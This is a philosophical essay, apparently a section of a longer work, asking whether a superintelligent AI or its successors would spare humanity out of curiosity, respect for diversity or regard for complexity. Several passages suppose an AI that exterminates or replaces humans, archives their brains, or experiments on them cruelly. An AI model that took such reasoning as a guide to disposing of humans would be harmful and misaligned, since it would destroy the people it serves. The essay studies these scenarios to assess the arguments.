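Dekan's main reply is that humans may be too unpredictable to simulate. He appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to let them run. He also appeals to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. He uses a calculation from the physicist Michael Berry, in which predicting the ninth collision of billiard balls requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires allowing for every elementary particle in the universe.

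Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a simulation that went through every step might still be accurate, though it would be slow and require a lot of computation. Dekan also suggests that a human life may have no description shorter than the life itself. Even if that is true, it wouldn't rule out copying the life, since a computer can copy a file it can't compress.

Chaos is a better argument for keeping the originals. No scan is perfect, so simulated people would soon make different choices from the real ones, and an AI that wanted to know what the real ones did would have to watch them. But it might not want to know. Hardly anyone cares where a particular billiard ball stops after its 56th collision, because the answer depends on countless tiny influences and knowing it teaches you nothing general. If human behaviour is unpredictable only in this way, a curious AI could learn from simulations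 how people tend to behave and ignore what particular people actually do.

Dekan's argument is stronger where he mentions unexpected innovations and cultural shifts. If people keep producing new ideas that a simulation would miss, they remain worth watching. Human unpredictability gives the AI a reason to keep humans alive only if their surprises teach it something and simulated humans would be a poor substitute.

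One of Dekan's commenters thinks simulations would be a poor substitute for humans only until they became accurate. The AI would need some real humans to calibrate the simulations, but could then do without them. Dekan doubts that the simulations could ever be made accurate enough. The commenter adds that even if they could, the AI would need real humans to check the results. That is a reason to keep some humans, though perhaps not very many, for as long as checking is useful.

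Dekan also raises a moral problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks. Simulated people detailed enough to behave realistically might be conscious, in which case switching them off would kill them. This concern would stop only an AI that already cared about simulated people, and that AI would have a much better reason than curiosity to spare the original humans.

Extinction is also hard to undo. An AI that destroyed humanity might later think of a question that only humans could have answered. Suppose that the AI gives up 1 unit of value a century by keeping humans, and that each century there is one chance in 1,000 that they will answer a question worth 5,000 units. Keeping them is then worth 5 units a century on average, more than the 1 unit it gives up. If the AI learned enough for the chance to fall to one in 10,000, keeping them would be worth only half a unit a century, and the AI would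 do better without them.

This reply does not depend on the first link, because an AI with no curiosity would also want to avoid destroying information it might need. For example, the commenter who brought up calibration suggests that the AI might one day meet other AIs in space, and that simulations of civilisations like ours could help it predict how they would behave.

But an archive could preserve much of this information without keeping anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing in If Anyone Builds It whether an AI would find us fascinating, imagine one that keeps human brains in amber, or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. It might sell copies of the file to distant aliens, who might run the people in it for their own purposes. They consider this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after superintelligence, but not a happy one.

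An archive leaves out everything humans have not done yet. Musk makes this point when he tells Patel that an AI that eliminated humanity could no longer see how humanity might evolve. The AI could revive people from their scans or grow new ones from stored DNA, but their history would differ from the one living humans would have had. The reply from irreversibility therefore gives the AI a reason to keep at least an archive. It gives the AI a reason to keep today's people alive only if the AI wants to see what they and their descendants will do, or if its archive is missing something important.

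### Whether humans would live well

An AI that needed humans alive might not need them to be happy. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, but according to Astral Codex Ten, they then went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

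A defender of the prediction could reply that mistreating humans would spoil the data. Biologists often study animals in the wild because captive animals behave differently, and an AI that wanted to see how humanity would develop might leave it free for the same reason. But that AI would also have a reason not to help people, since curing a disease or stopping a war would change the course of history too. And observation is often a poor way to find out what causes what, which is why scientists run experiments. One of Dekan's commenters describes a way to combine observation and experiment, with thousands of planets on which real people live ordinary lives under a fake sky.

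Musk told Kamath that exterminating humanity would be less interesting than watching "the continuation, if not the prosperity of humanity". This could mean that the AI would want humans to survive and perhaps even prosper, or that it would want them to survive whether or not they prospered.

He also told Patel and Collison that our universe may be a simulation, and that whoever runs such simulations probably shuts down the boring ones. Collison joked that humanity had been "renewed for the next season". If being interesting does keep our universe running, that is little comfort, because television shows usually hold an audience by putting their characters through trouble.

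### If the prediction fails

If the curiosity prediction is wrong, nothing follows directly about the interest argument, but the second link is indirectly connected to it. If successors could make something far more interesting out of the resources that humans use, a curious AI would have less reason to keep humans. It would also be harder to use the interest argument to show that a world with humans is better all told. But that difficulty would arise because a better use for the resources exists, and it would be just as serious if the AI kept humans anyway.

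## Diversity as a good in itself, and how much humans add to it

A defender of humans could appeal to diversity instead of interest. A drawer that holds a spoon, a key and a button has more variety than a drawer of three spoons, whether or not anyone opens it. Humans might make the world better by differing from everything else in it, even if their successors found them dull. This argument works only if diversity is good in itself and humans add a fair amount of it.

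### The angel and the stone

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought that an angel is better than a stone, but that two angels are not therefore better than one angel and one stone. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) cites this remark as an early example of the intuition that, all else equal, two types of thing are better than one.

The intuition in favor of variety is weaker than it seems. Suppose an angel by itself is worth 100 and a stone is worth 1. Together they are worth 101, so two angels are worse only if the second angel adds less than 1. Someone who values variety might think the second angel adds only 90, and would still choose two angels. Likewise, someone can value variety and still think more successors would be better than humans, if each successor is worth far more than a human.

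A bolder idea is that the world is best if it contains every kind of thing that could exist. The historian Arthur Lovejoy called this the principle of plenitude and traced it through two thousand years of philosophy in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He began with Plato's *Timaeus*, in which the maker of the world is good and therefore free of envy, and wants the world to be complete, with mortal creatures as well as gods. Later writers arranged these kinds in an unbroken chain from God and the angels down through humans and animals to lifeless matter.

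Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, writing around 1700, thought that God had chosen the best of all possible worlds and that its variety was part of what made it best. He remarked that a library of a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil would be poor. The same idea helped him explain why a good God allows evil. According to Heyd's *Cultural diversity and biodiversity* (2010), Leibniz held that a created world could have avoided evil only by having no distinctions in it, and that such a world would not have been the best.

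Plenitude gives humans a secure place in the world, but it does the same for tapeworms and every possible successor to humans. The Earth also can't hold every possible kind of thing at once, so anyone who had to choose between humans and some new kind of being would need another reason.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe defend the more modest claim that diversity has some value of its own. They start from Andy Stirling's definition, in which a group's diversity depends on its variety (how many categories it has), balance (how evenly its members are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Because they count disparity, Baum and Owe would rather save a rodent species and a frog species than a rodent species and a marsupial species, which are both mammals.

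Under this definition, only groups can be diverse, so a single frog has no diversity. How much diversity humans add therefore depends on what else is in the world, and it can change even if humans stay the same.

The first of Baum and Owe's three thought experiments is a version of Moore's isolation test. The universe is about to vanish, and humanity's last act is to launch a capsule that will survive with three objects inside. Nobody will ever open it. Given a supply of cups, balls and shoes, Baum and Owe would send one of each, because they think a second cup would add less value than the first, and a third less still.

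Baum and Owe note, however, that the cup, ball and shoe might be valuable only as the last relics of human civilisation, just as Napoleon's hat is valuable because Napoleon wore it. So they replace them with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", invented objects that can exist only inside the capsule. We know nothing about these objects except that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe would still send one of each, and would hope for one of each if a random process filled the capsule. They conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

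But a person might want one of each just to be safe. If we know nothing about blarghs, three blarghs could be three of something dreadful, and a mixed capsule makes it less likely that everything in it is bad. Choosing at random does not remove this motive, because people can also hope to avoid the worst outcome of a lottery. We do know about cups, balls and shoes, but those are relics. A cleaner test would use objects that have no history, that we know everything about, and that are equally good individually. Some people would still feel that one of each was better, though I suspect others would not mind either way.

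Baum and Owe extend the test to people. The law professor Patrick Shin argued that it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of violent bank robbers, or of their hostages, and that racial diversity therefore matters only in some settings, such as education. Baum and Owe would still prefer a racially diverse gang in the capsule if the robbers' lives there would go equally well either way.

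The second thought experiment tests whether more diversity is always better. In it, a box makes whatever is put inside as diverse as possible and changes nothing else about it. The box takes no effort to use and could hold the Amazon rainforest or the whole human population. Baum and Owe feel a conflict between the intuition that if diversity is good, more of it must be better, and the intuition that there is a happy medium, as in a painting that is neither too plain nor too messy. The philosopher Katie McShane has described a world with too much biodiversity, where living things differ so much that nature has hardly any unity.

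They lean towards using the box. In real ecosystems and societies, too much diversity can stop things from working, and they suspect this makes us wary even in an imaginary case where that can't happen. They also think the happy medium may be more a matter of artistic taste than of morality, and that very diverse systems may put us off only because our minds can't take them in.

The box also shows how much depends on the definition of diversity. Suppose it gave everyone a shared first language and a second language chosen for the sake of diversity. It could give each person a different second language unrelated to all the others, create one huge family of related languages, or give some languages many speakers and others few. Baum and Owe tentatively want diversity in the overall pattern as well as in the parts. Given room for 100 things, they would prefer 80 to 90 types, with more members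 of some types than others, to 100 types with one of each. This brings back something like the happy medium, since they would stop adding types well before the room ran out.

The third thought experiment asks how much diversity matters compared with other things. A genie offers to rearrange the whole cosmos in whatever way is morally best. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement might be a single blissful pattern of atoms, repeated across every galaxy. That would contain a great deal of well-being and almost no diversity. Baum and Owe disagree about what to do. One would use diversity only to break ties between arrangements that were otherwise equally good. The other would give up some well-being for diversity, but not much.

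Valuing diversity only as a tie-breaker, or giving it a small weight, provides little reason to keep humans. Suppose successors could produce 1,000,001 units of well-being by using the Earth for themselves, or 1,000,000 by leaving it to humans. Someone who used diversity only to break ties would have to favour the world without humans, because it contains more well-being. Someone who gave diversity a small weight might favour keeping humans, but only while the difference in well-being stayed small.

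### Stupidity, sickness and pain

One objection is that anyone who values diversity for its own sake would have to welcome bad things. Bouville (2007) argues in *Is diversity good?* that if diversity were the only good or the greatest one, a population of mostly clever, healthy people would have to promote stupidity and sickness. It would also have to put more women in prison, because women make up a small share of prisoners. He concludes that diversity is at most one good among others, and perhaps so minor that it could only break ties.

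This argument works against ranking diversity above all other values, and Baum and Owe accept it. But it doesn't settle whether the variety that sickness adds is slightly good, even though sickness makes the world worse overall. Anyone who thinks diversity is always good seems committed to saying it is.

Baum and Owe discuss this objection mainly in terms of money, because the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar made a similar one about wealth: a rich population could become more diverse by making some people poor. They compare a policy that results in two wealthy families with one that results in a wealthy family and a poor one. If all four families are equally happy, it is no longer obvious that the first policy is better. They think the objection is persuasive in large part because poverty usually harms people.

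They also distinguish diversity of types from diversity of amounts. People who value diversity usually have types in mind, such as species or languages. Wealth differs in amount, since a poor person just has less of what a rich person has. They admit that the distinction is not always clear, because carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are two types of gas but differ in how many oxygen atoms they contain.

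This distinction does not settle the case of sickness, though, because diseases also come in types, and someone who engineered a new virus would add a new type to the world. Baum and Owe's discussion of pain offers a better answer. They imagine that the capsule has to carry three people in excruciating pain, and ask whether three different types of pain would be better than one. They find the question hard, but tentatively prefer one type. If they are right, variety among bad things has no value and may even make matters worse, so the novelty of a disease does not make it valuable.

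If variety is good only among things that aren't bad, the fact that humans are different improves the world only if human life is not bad on the whole. Anyone who uses diversity to defend humans therefore also needs a separate argument about how well human lives go.

### Breeding new species

Another objection is that if more kinds are better, we should be breeding new species without end, which hardly anyone believes. The forum post *What is the value of a species?* argues that we do not value the sheer number of species, since people show little interest in breeding new ones and are often willing to eradicate the mosquitoes that carry disease.

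According to the lecture slides *Valuing Species*, Lilly-Marlene Russow's essay "Why Do Species Matter?" uses similar cases, orioles and laboratory rats, to show that mere diversity of species isn't what matters. Ornithologists have sometimes classed the Baltimore oriole and Bullock's oriole as one species and sometimes as two. Each change alters the number of species but not the birds themselves, and it would be strange to think that the world got better or worse as a result. Breeders have also produced many strains of rat for research, and few people would say that a new strain enriches nature.

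The simplest reply for someone who values diversity is that a thing can be good without anyone having a duty to make as much of it as possible. Another poem might make the world slightly better, but poets don't have a duty to write constantly. Creating new species also takes money and land, and some of the new species would harm existing ones.

A second reply is that new strains of rat add so little because they are so similar to the old ones, and that splitting the orioles into separate species adds nothing because the birds are as different as they were before. Both cases count against valuing the number of species, but not against valuing how different living things are from one another.

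A third reply is to accept the conclusion. If a new and very different form of life took no effort to create and did no harm, perhaps its existence would be good. Baum and Owe seem committed to this, since they lean towards using the box.

These replies save the value of diversity but make it less useful for defending humans. If a new kind counts for as much as an old one, successors could replace humans with a newly invented kind of mind without making the world less diverse. Anyone who says that something would still be lost has to believe that humans have a value no substitute could replace, which is a separate idea from diversity.

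Elliott Sober raised a related difficulty in the 1980s. The world has millions of species, so losing one reduces its diversity very slightly, yet some environmentalists are greatly troubled by any extinction. An environmentalist might answer that if we dismiss each loss because it is small, we will end up with wholesale extinction. According to Karkathar's *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober responds that a slippery slope argument does not establish whether we are at the top of the slope or near the bottom. Baum and Owe reply that Sober's point shows only that these environmentalists must value something besides diversity, such as the species themselves.

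Neil Levy applied Sober's reasoning to cultures. He imagined an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority, until the minority culture is gone. The people who use it may be better off. Many of us still feel that something bad has happened, but in a world with many cultures the drop in diversity seems too small to explain that feeling. The case would be much the same if human beings chose, one at a time, to become uploaded minds until no biological humans were left.

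Humans are now the only species on Earth that writes, farms and does mathematics, so losing them would greatly reduce diversity by those standards. In a future with a million kinds of intelligent being, losing humans would be more like losing one species of beetle.

### Who the diversity is for

Russow and Sober both explained the value of species in terms of beauty. As Kazez (2023) summarises Russow's view in *MODULE 1*, a set of course notes, individual tigers are beautiful, but the species is not. On this view, we should protect tigers because we value the chance to see more of them, and because future people would miss that chance if tigers died out. Sober compared species with works of art, which are also more precious when they are rare. According to Heyd, he thought that neither has any value apart from human appreciation.

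If this is right, diversity has no value in a world where nobody appreciates it. Heyd describes a view on which, in a world without humans, natural diversity would be worth no more than the treasures of the Louvre. In a world run by successors, humans would be in the position of the tigers, and their value as part of nature's variety would depend on whether successors enjoyed encountering them. Russow also thought that some animals are more beautiful than others, so humans might not rank highly.

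Morrow (2023) defends the intrinsic value of biodiversity in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, but only in what she calls a weak sense. A thing has weak intrinsic value if it is valuable, or if people value it, for reasons other than its usefulness. This does not imply that we have duties to it, or that its value would exist without anyone to recognise it. Her case rests partly on features of biodiversity such as its complexity and uniqueness, and partly on the number of people who sincerely value the variety of life. The countries that joined the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, endorsed biodiversity's intrinsic value in the treaty's opening words. Morrow argues that when many people hold a value and nobody can show that it is harmful or objectionable, those who want to ignore it have the burden of proof.

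This is a reasonable way for people to decide what to protect, but much of it does not apply in a world that people no longer run. The fact that many humans value variety gives successors a reason to preserve it only if they care what humans value, or if variety would be valuable anyway. Morrow also uses "biodiversity" to mean roughly the number of species, and humans add one species to that number.

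### Three ways to measure diversity

How much diversity humans add depends on how it is measured. Scholars do not agree on a definition even of biodiversity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* notes, and they have proposed dozens of ways to measure it.

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of species. By this measure, adding humans to a world without them raises its score by one, whether there are eight billion humans or eight. Adding all the cockroaches would raise it by more than 4,000, because there are that many species of them. But counting species ignores how different they are from each other. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) gives the example of two meadows with ten species each. The one with ten dramatically different plants seems more diverse than the one with ten species of grass.

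The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure based on distances in his article "On Diversity" (1992). It requires a number for how far apart any two kinds are, perhaps based on their genes. The diversity V of a set of kinds S is then

V(S) = the largest value, over every kind x in S, of V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)

where d is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour among the kinds that remain, and a set with only one kind in it scores zero. In other words, one removes a kind, writes down its distance from the nearest of the others, and carries on until only one kind is left. The diversity is the sum of these distances. If the order of removal makes a difference, one uses the order that gives the largest sum.

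Suppose a pond contains two species of frog at a distance of 1 from each other, and a newt at a distance of 9 from both. On Weitzman's measure, the pond's diversity is 1 + 9 = 10. Losing one frog species would reduce it by only 1, because the other is so similar, while losing the newt would reduce it by 9. The measure ignores population size, so the pond's diversity is the same with one newt as with a thousand.

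Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised a family of measures that take account of both similarity and numbers. The members of the family differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds, which depends on a setting called the order, written q. At order 0, rare kinds have the greatest influence, and they have less as q rises. The order-2 measure has the simplest formula:

D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j

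D is the diversity, p_i is the share of the world's individuals that belong to kind i, and p_j is the share that belong to kind j. Z_ij is the similarity between kinds i and j, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. Σ means adding up p_i × Z_ij × p_j for every pair of kinds, including each kind paired with itself.

The sum is the expected similarity between two individuals picked at random, with the first put back before the second is picked. The formula divides 1 by this sum so that diversity is lower when individuals tend to be more similar. A world of n equally common kinds with nothing in common has a diversity of exactly n. Leinster and Meckes explain that a score of 32.8 therefore means that a community is nearly as diverse as one with 33 completely different species in equal numbers.

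### Humans, machines and cockroaches

In an invented example, a world contains two kinds of machine in equal shares, with a similarity of 0.5. Each kind paired with itself contributes 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum. The two kinds paired with each other contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which counts twice because either kind could come first. The sum is 0.75, so D = 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33.

Now add humans, so that each of the three kinds has a share of one third. If the similarity between humans and each kind of machine is 0.1, then

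D = 9 / (3 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1) = 9 / 4.4 = 2.05

The 3 comes from pairing each kind with itself, and the other terms come from pairing the machines with each other and with humans. If humans have a similarity of 0.5 to each kind of machine, D is only 9/6 = 1.50. If cockroaches replace the humans, with a similarity of 0.05 to each kind of machine, D is 9/4.2 = 2.14.

The table compares these results with the other two measures. For Weitzman's measure, the distance between two kinds is 1 minus their similarity.

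| World | Number of kinds | Weitzman's measure | Leinster–Cobbold measure, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of machine | 2 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The machines and humans (similarity 0.5) | 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| The machines and humans (similarity 0.1) | 3 | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| The machines and cockroaches (similarity 0.05) | 3 | 1.45 | 2.14 |

Both measures that account for differences rank cockroaches above humans, because cockroaches are less like the machines and neither formula includes how good, clever or happy a kind is. A machine with nothing in common with the first two kinds would score higher than either cockroaches or humans, with a D of 2.25.

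A defender of humans could question the similarities. In *Entropy and Diversity*, Leinster (2020) stresses that these measures are almost completely neutral about what similarity means. It could be the percentage of genes that two species share, or the proportion of listed traits that both have or both lack. Machines have no genes, so on a genetic measure humans and cockroaches would be equally unlike them and would add the same amount. On a list of mental abilities, humans would resemble the machines more than cockroaches do, and so add less. But if the list included burying the dead, telling jokes and keeping pets, humans might resemble the machines less than cockroaches do, and so add more.

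It is hard to choose the list of traits without first deciding which differences matter. Heyd thinks this is true of diversity in general. One supermarket may stock more kinds of soup and another more brands of fewer kinds, and he holds that no absolute measure can determine which offers more variety. If he is right, a defender who picked traits that favour humans would be relying on a judgement that those traits are valuable, and the formula would only express that judgement as a number.

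A better reply is that the example treats all humans as identical, when they differ in language, religion, temperament and much else. If two humans picked at random had an average similarity of 0.7 instead of 1, D for the machines and humans would rise from 2.05 to 2.20, above the cockroaches' 2.14. Cockroaches vary too, but presumably less on a measure of culture or personality. So humans can add more diversity than cockroaches, but only on some choices of what to compare. The machines might also differ among themselves, perhaps far more than humans do.

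The example also favours humans by making them a third of the population. If they were only 1% of it, with the machines sharing the rest equally, adding humans at a similarity of 0.1 would raise D only from 1.33 to 1.36. At order 0, which gives rare kinds more weight, D would rise to 1.42. A small group of humans in a vast machine civilisation would therefore add little diversity unless we chose a measure that emphasises rare kinds.

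These measures also depend only on shares, not on total numbers. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity stays the same. Likewise, a disaster that killed half of all humans and destroyed half of all machines would leave D unchanged, so the change in diversity is a poor guide to how much has been lost.

The similarity between humans and their successors matters most. In the example, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts what humans add to D from 0.71 to 0.17. Successors modeled on us, such as uploaded minds or machines that learned to think from human writing, would therefore reduce our contribution. They may also be the successors people would most like to have.

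Adding humans could even make a world of such successors less diverse. Suppose humanity had two kinds of descendant that had developed in opposite directions, so that each was more like humans than like the other. If their similarity to each other was 0.5 and each one's similarity to humans was 0.9, adding an equal share of humans would lower D from 1.33 to 1.18. Two individuals picked at random would then be more alike on average, because humans would closely resemble both kinds.

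## Complexity and whether it has value

Unlike diversity, which only a group can have, complexity can belong to a single thing. A defender of humans who finds that diversity does little to support their case might therefore argue that complex things make the world better, and that the human brain is among the most complex things known.

This argument needs a definition of complexity, because people use the word for different things. A tangle of fishing line would take longer to describe exactly than a wristwatch, since every loop lies in a different place, but most people would call the watch more complex. They are wrong if complexity means the length of an exact description. A defender of humans who means something else has to define it and explain why having more of it makes a world better.

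### Why noise comes first

The best-known formal measure takes its name from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov:

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x

Here x is a string of ones and zeros, such as the lamp recording that illustrated Schmidhuber's account of interest. A short program can produce a recording that repeats a short pattern, but if coin tosses controlled the lamp, the shortest program would almost certainly have to list all 1,000 results.

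This is because there are 2^1000 possible recordings of that length but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one recording in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Almost every string is therefore about as complex as a string of its length can be. Ay, Müller and Szkoła object in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) that this measure doesn't match the intuitive idea of complexity, because strings of coin tosses score very highly but have no interesting structure.

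We can apply the measure to a physical object by listing the position of every atom to some fixed precision. A perfect crystal has a short description, which gives the arrangement of a few atoms and an instruction to repeat it. A gas needs separate numbers for every molecule. A brain falls between them, because its cells contain many of the same molecules and structures, which a program can describe once and reuse.

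Putting a brain through a blender would therefore raise its Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who thinks this kind of complexity makes the world better would have to count the blending as an improvement in at least one respect. They would also have to welcome Alexander's AI that replaces humans with random noise.

### Depth and regularity

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure based on time. An object's logical depth is roughly how long its shortest program takes to run:

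depth(x) = least running time of any program that outputs x and is at most c bits longer than K(x)

Without the allowance c, a program one bit shorter but far slower could decide the result. Bennett's example of a deep object was an almanac of the positions of the moon and planets. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and the positions on a single day, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the rest. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its program just copies out a list.

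Living things are probably deep. Computing a human being from the shortest description may well require simulating something like the history of evolution, which took billions of years. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, so if a deep object is lost, replacing it may take a long time.

But copying a deep object is quick, and the copy is as deep as the original, so a successor that valued depth could scan humanity and store the file. Depth also measures the work that went into an object, whether or not that work had a purpose, so the stored results of a long and useless calculation could be deeper than a symphony.

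In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette, a former MIT student, give another reason to doubt that running time is a good guide to complexity. They point out that some short, fast programs produce very complicated patterns. Cream also forms elaborate swirls in coffee within seconds.

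The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd took a different approach, which was to separate an object's regularities from its accidents and measure only the regularities. They named the result effective complexity. In the version by Ay and colleagues, a theory E of a string gives a probability to every string that might have occurred. K(E) is the number of bits needed to state the theory. H(E), its entropy, is roughly the number of further bits needed to pick out one typical outcome. A good theory makes x a typical outcome and keeps the total, K(E) + H(E), close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is then

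the smallest K(E) of any good theory of x

Suppose it takes 30 bits to say "a fair coin tossed 1,000 times". Two theories of the coin-toss recording have the same total:

| Theory | Bits to state it | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin tossed 1,000 times | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 |
| Exactly this sequence | 1,030 | 0 | 1,030 |

The effective complexity is the smaller figure in the first column of numbers, 30 bits, so random noise counts as simple by this measure. If someone had used the lamp to send a long diary in Morse code, the figure would be much higher, because a good theory would have to cover the code, English grammar and the diarist's habits.

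Effective complexity may give a defender of humans less support than it appears to. Aaronson and colleagues show that sophistication, a close relative of effective complexity, almost never becomes large for the output of a short program that uses random numbers, because the program is the theory and everything else about the output is accident. The same reasoning seems to apply to brains, if they came from simple physical laws, a simple early universe and a very large number of accidents. The best theory of a brain would then be a short statement of physics, and by this measure the brain would be almost as simple as a crystal.

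The usual remedy is to restrict which theories count, for example by excluding those that take too long to run. Nobody can derive a brain from the Big Bang in a reasonable time, so a usable theory has to include neurons, memories and language. Under that restriction, brains count as complex again, but how complex depends on the time allowed.

Nobody can calculate these measures for real brains. The table gives reasoned guesses, with a time limit on the theories in the last column.

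| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, perfect crystal | Very low | Low | Low |
| Gas | Highest, atom for atom | Low | Low |
| Human brain | High, but lower than a gas of the same atoms | High | High |
| Planet-sized computer full of random data | Enormous | That of its design | That of its design |
| Planet-sized computer running a civilisation | Probably enormous | Probably above the brain | Probably above the brain |

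Filling the computer with random data does not increase its depth or effective complexity, though its design may already score highly on both. If it runs a civilisation with its own languages, sciences and histories, it probably scores higher than a single brain on every measure, and perhaps higher than all of humanity. The measures that rank brains above gases would therefore also rank a sufficiently elaborate successor above humans.

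### Cream in coffee

In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson recalls that Carroll opened a conference by asking why the "complexity" or "interestingness" of physical systems seems to rise and then fall. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, only rises in a closed system. A cup of coffee is easy to describe when the cream sits on top, and again when everything is light brown. In between, there may be swirls and tendrils that would take much longer to describe.

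Aaronson and colleagues tried to reproduce this on a computer with a "coffee automaton", a square grid whose top half starts full of cream and whose bottom half starts full of coffee. In one version, each step swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the other, each step moves every cream particle one cell in a random direction, and any number of them can share a cell.

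They measured "apparent complexity", the complexity that remains after blurring. They replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream or mixed, and compressed the resulting picture with the program gzip. They used the size of the compressed file to estimate the cup's complexity, and the compressed size of the unblurred picture to estimate its entropy.

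Entropy rose in both versions, while complexity rose and then fell. But the team suspected that some of the complexity was spurious. Where the average lay close to the cutoff between two categories, tiny fluctuations put neighbouring cells in different categories and produced a speckled border. When the team used seven categories and smoothed out the borders, the rise in complexity nearly disappeared in the version where particles could share a cell, but remained in the version with swaps.

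That result was wrong too. In an update to his blog post about *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson explained that the mathematician Brent Werness had found a serious error within days. An earlier theorem implied that the version with swaps never becomes complex either, and the rise in the data probably came from speckled borders that the smoothing had missed. Aaronson stood by the measure and the general idea that complexity rises and falls, but accepted that he and his coauthors had picked a bad example.

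On his podcast in June 2025, Carroll described a new version that does become complex. It slides randomly sized blocks of the grid horizontally or vertically, instead of swapping single particles. He compared this to stirring with a spoon. He thinks complexity may depend on this sort of coordinated movement over long distances, which gravity also produces. He and his co-authors had not yet published the revised paper.

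Ruijgrok (2026), in *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, found that complexity rises and then falls even without stirring. The paper simulates cream spreading through a one-dimensional cup, divided into 20 layers and 12 shades, and counts the runs of adjacent layers with the same shade. The count starts at 2, with white above black, climbs to 12 and ends at 1. But with 12 shades, a steady fade from light to dark can have at most 12 runs, and a short formula can describe such a fade. Ruijgrok's result is therefore compatible with the correction. Spreading alone makes the cup slightly harder to describe for a while, but it doesn't produce the swirls people have in mind when they call the cup complex.

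*Measuring Complexity through Average Symmetry* (2015) uses a different measure, based on symmetry, and also reports that complexity peaks partway through the spread of a simulated gas from one half of a box to the other.

Carroll thinks the complexity of the universe follows the same curve as that of the stirred cup. The universe was nearly featureless just after the Big Bang, and in about 10^100 years it will be almost empty. A description of it today would have to include galaxies, planets, living things and books. He can't say how close we are to the peak. Star formation peaked about four billion years after the Big Bang, but technology may only be getting started.

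If complexity makes a world better, the present era is an unusually good one, and humans contribute to it. How much they contribute depends on how much we blur the picture. In a picture of the galaxy made of blocks a light-year wide, the Earth looks the same with or without people. With no blurring, the coffee is most complex when fully mixed. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of blurring might reflect the investigator's prejudices. They answer that some choices are natural, because particles interact with their neighbours and large features are easier to see than small ones.

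That answer is fair in physics but less helpful in an argument about value. A successor with sharper senses might blur the world differently and disagree about which things are complex, and it would be odd if the worth of human life depended on whose senses were used to judge complexity.

### Unity among diverse parts

The philosopher Robert Nozick connected complexity and value more closely in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), where he suggested that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which is higher the more diverse its parts are and the more tightly they fit together. A crystal has unity but little diversity, and a gas has little unity. A painting has a good deal of both if its many shapes and colours form a single design. The proposal also fits a familiar ranking that puts people above animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks.

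This account has the advantage over the formal measures of explaining why complexity might be good. It also gives a reason to value humans that does not depend on anyone finding them interesting.

Organised cruelty is perhaps the most serious counterexample. Imagine a secret police force with informers, clerks, drivers, interrogators and a vast archive, all working smoothly together to terrorise a country. Its parts are very diverse and highly unified. A disorganised force whose departments lost each other's files would have less organic unity, but nearly everyone would think it was better.

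A defender of Nozick could reply that the force has some value as an organisation but destroys far more unity elsewhere, by breaking up families and friendships. This reply works for many real police states, but terror doesn't always make a life less unified. A prisoner who organises every thought and habit around avoiding punishment might have a more unified life than a contented person with several unrelated hobbies. The prisoner's life is still worse, and the obvious explanation is that it is full of fear.

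A less ambitious view is that organic unity is one good among several. The philosopher Hurka (2014) doubts that everything that seems good in itself can be reduced to one fundamental value. He thinks a theory should unify values where it can, but without ignoring any that seem compelling. On a view like his, organic unity could count in favour of humans, and pain could count separately against the secret police.

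Even so, organic unity gives only a weak reason to protect humans. A mind that combined the knowledge of a whole galaxy would presumably have far more organic unity than any human. Humans might make a successors' civilisation richer and more unified if they lived as neighbours who traded and argued with the successors. If they lived on a reserve that nobody visited, they would add new parts without much unity, although each person would still have the value of one organism.

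### A civilisation with no one conscious in it

On Earth, complexity and consciousness have so far tended to increase together. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes a long trend towards more of both, along with more knowledge and organisation. But he warns that much of this may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, nothing guarantees that evolution will continue in desirable directions.

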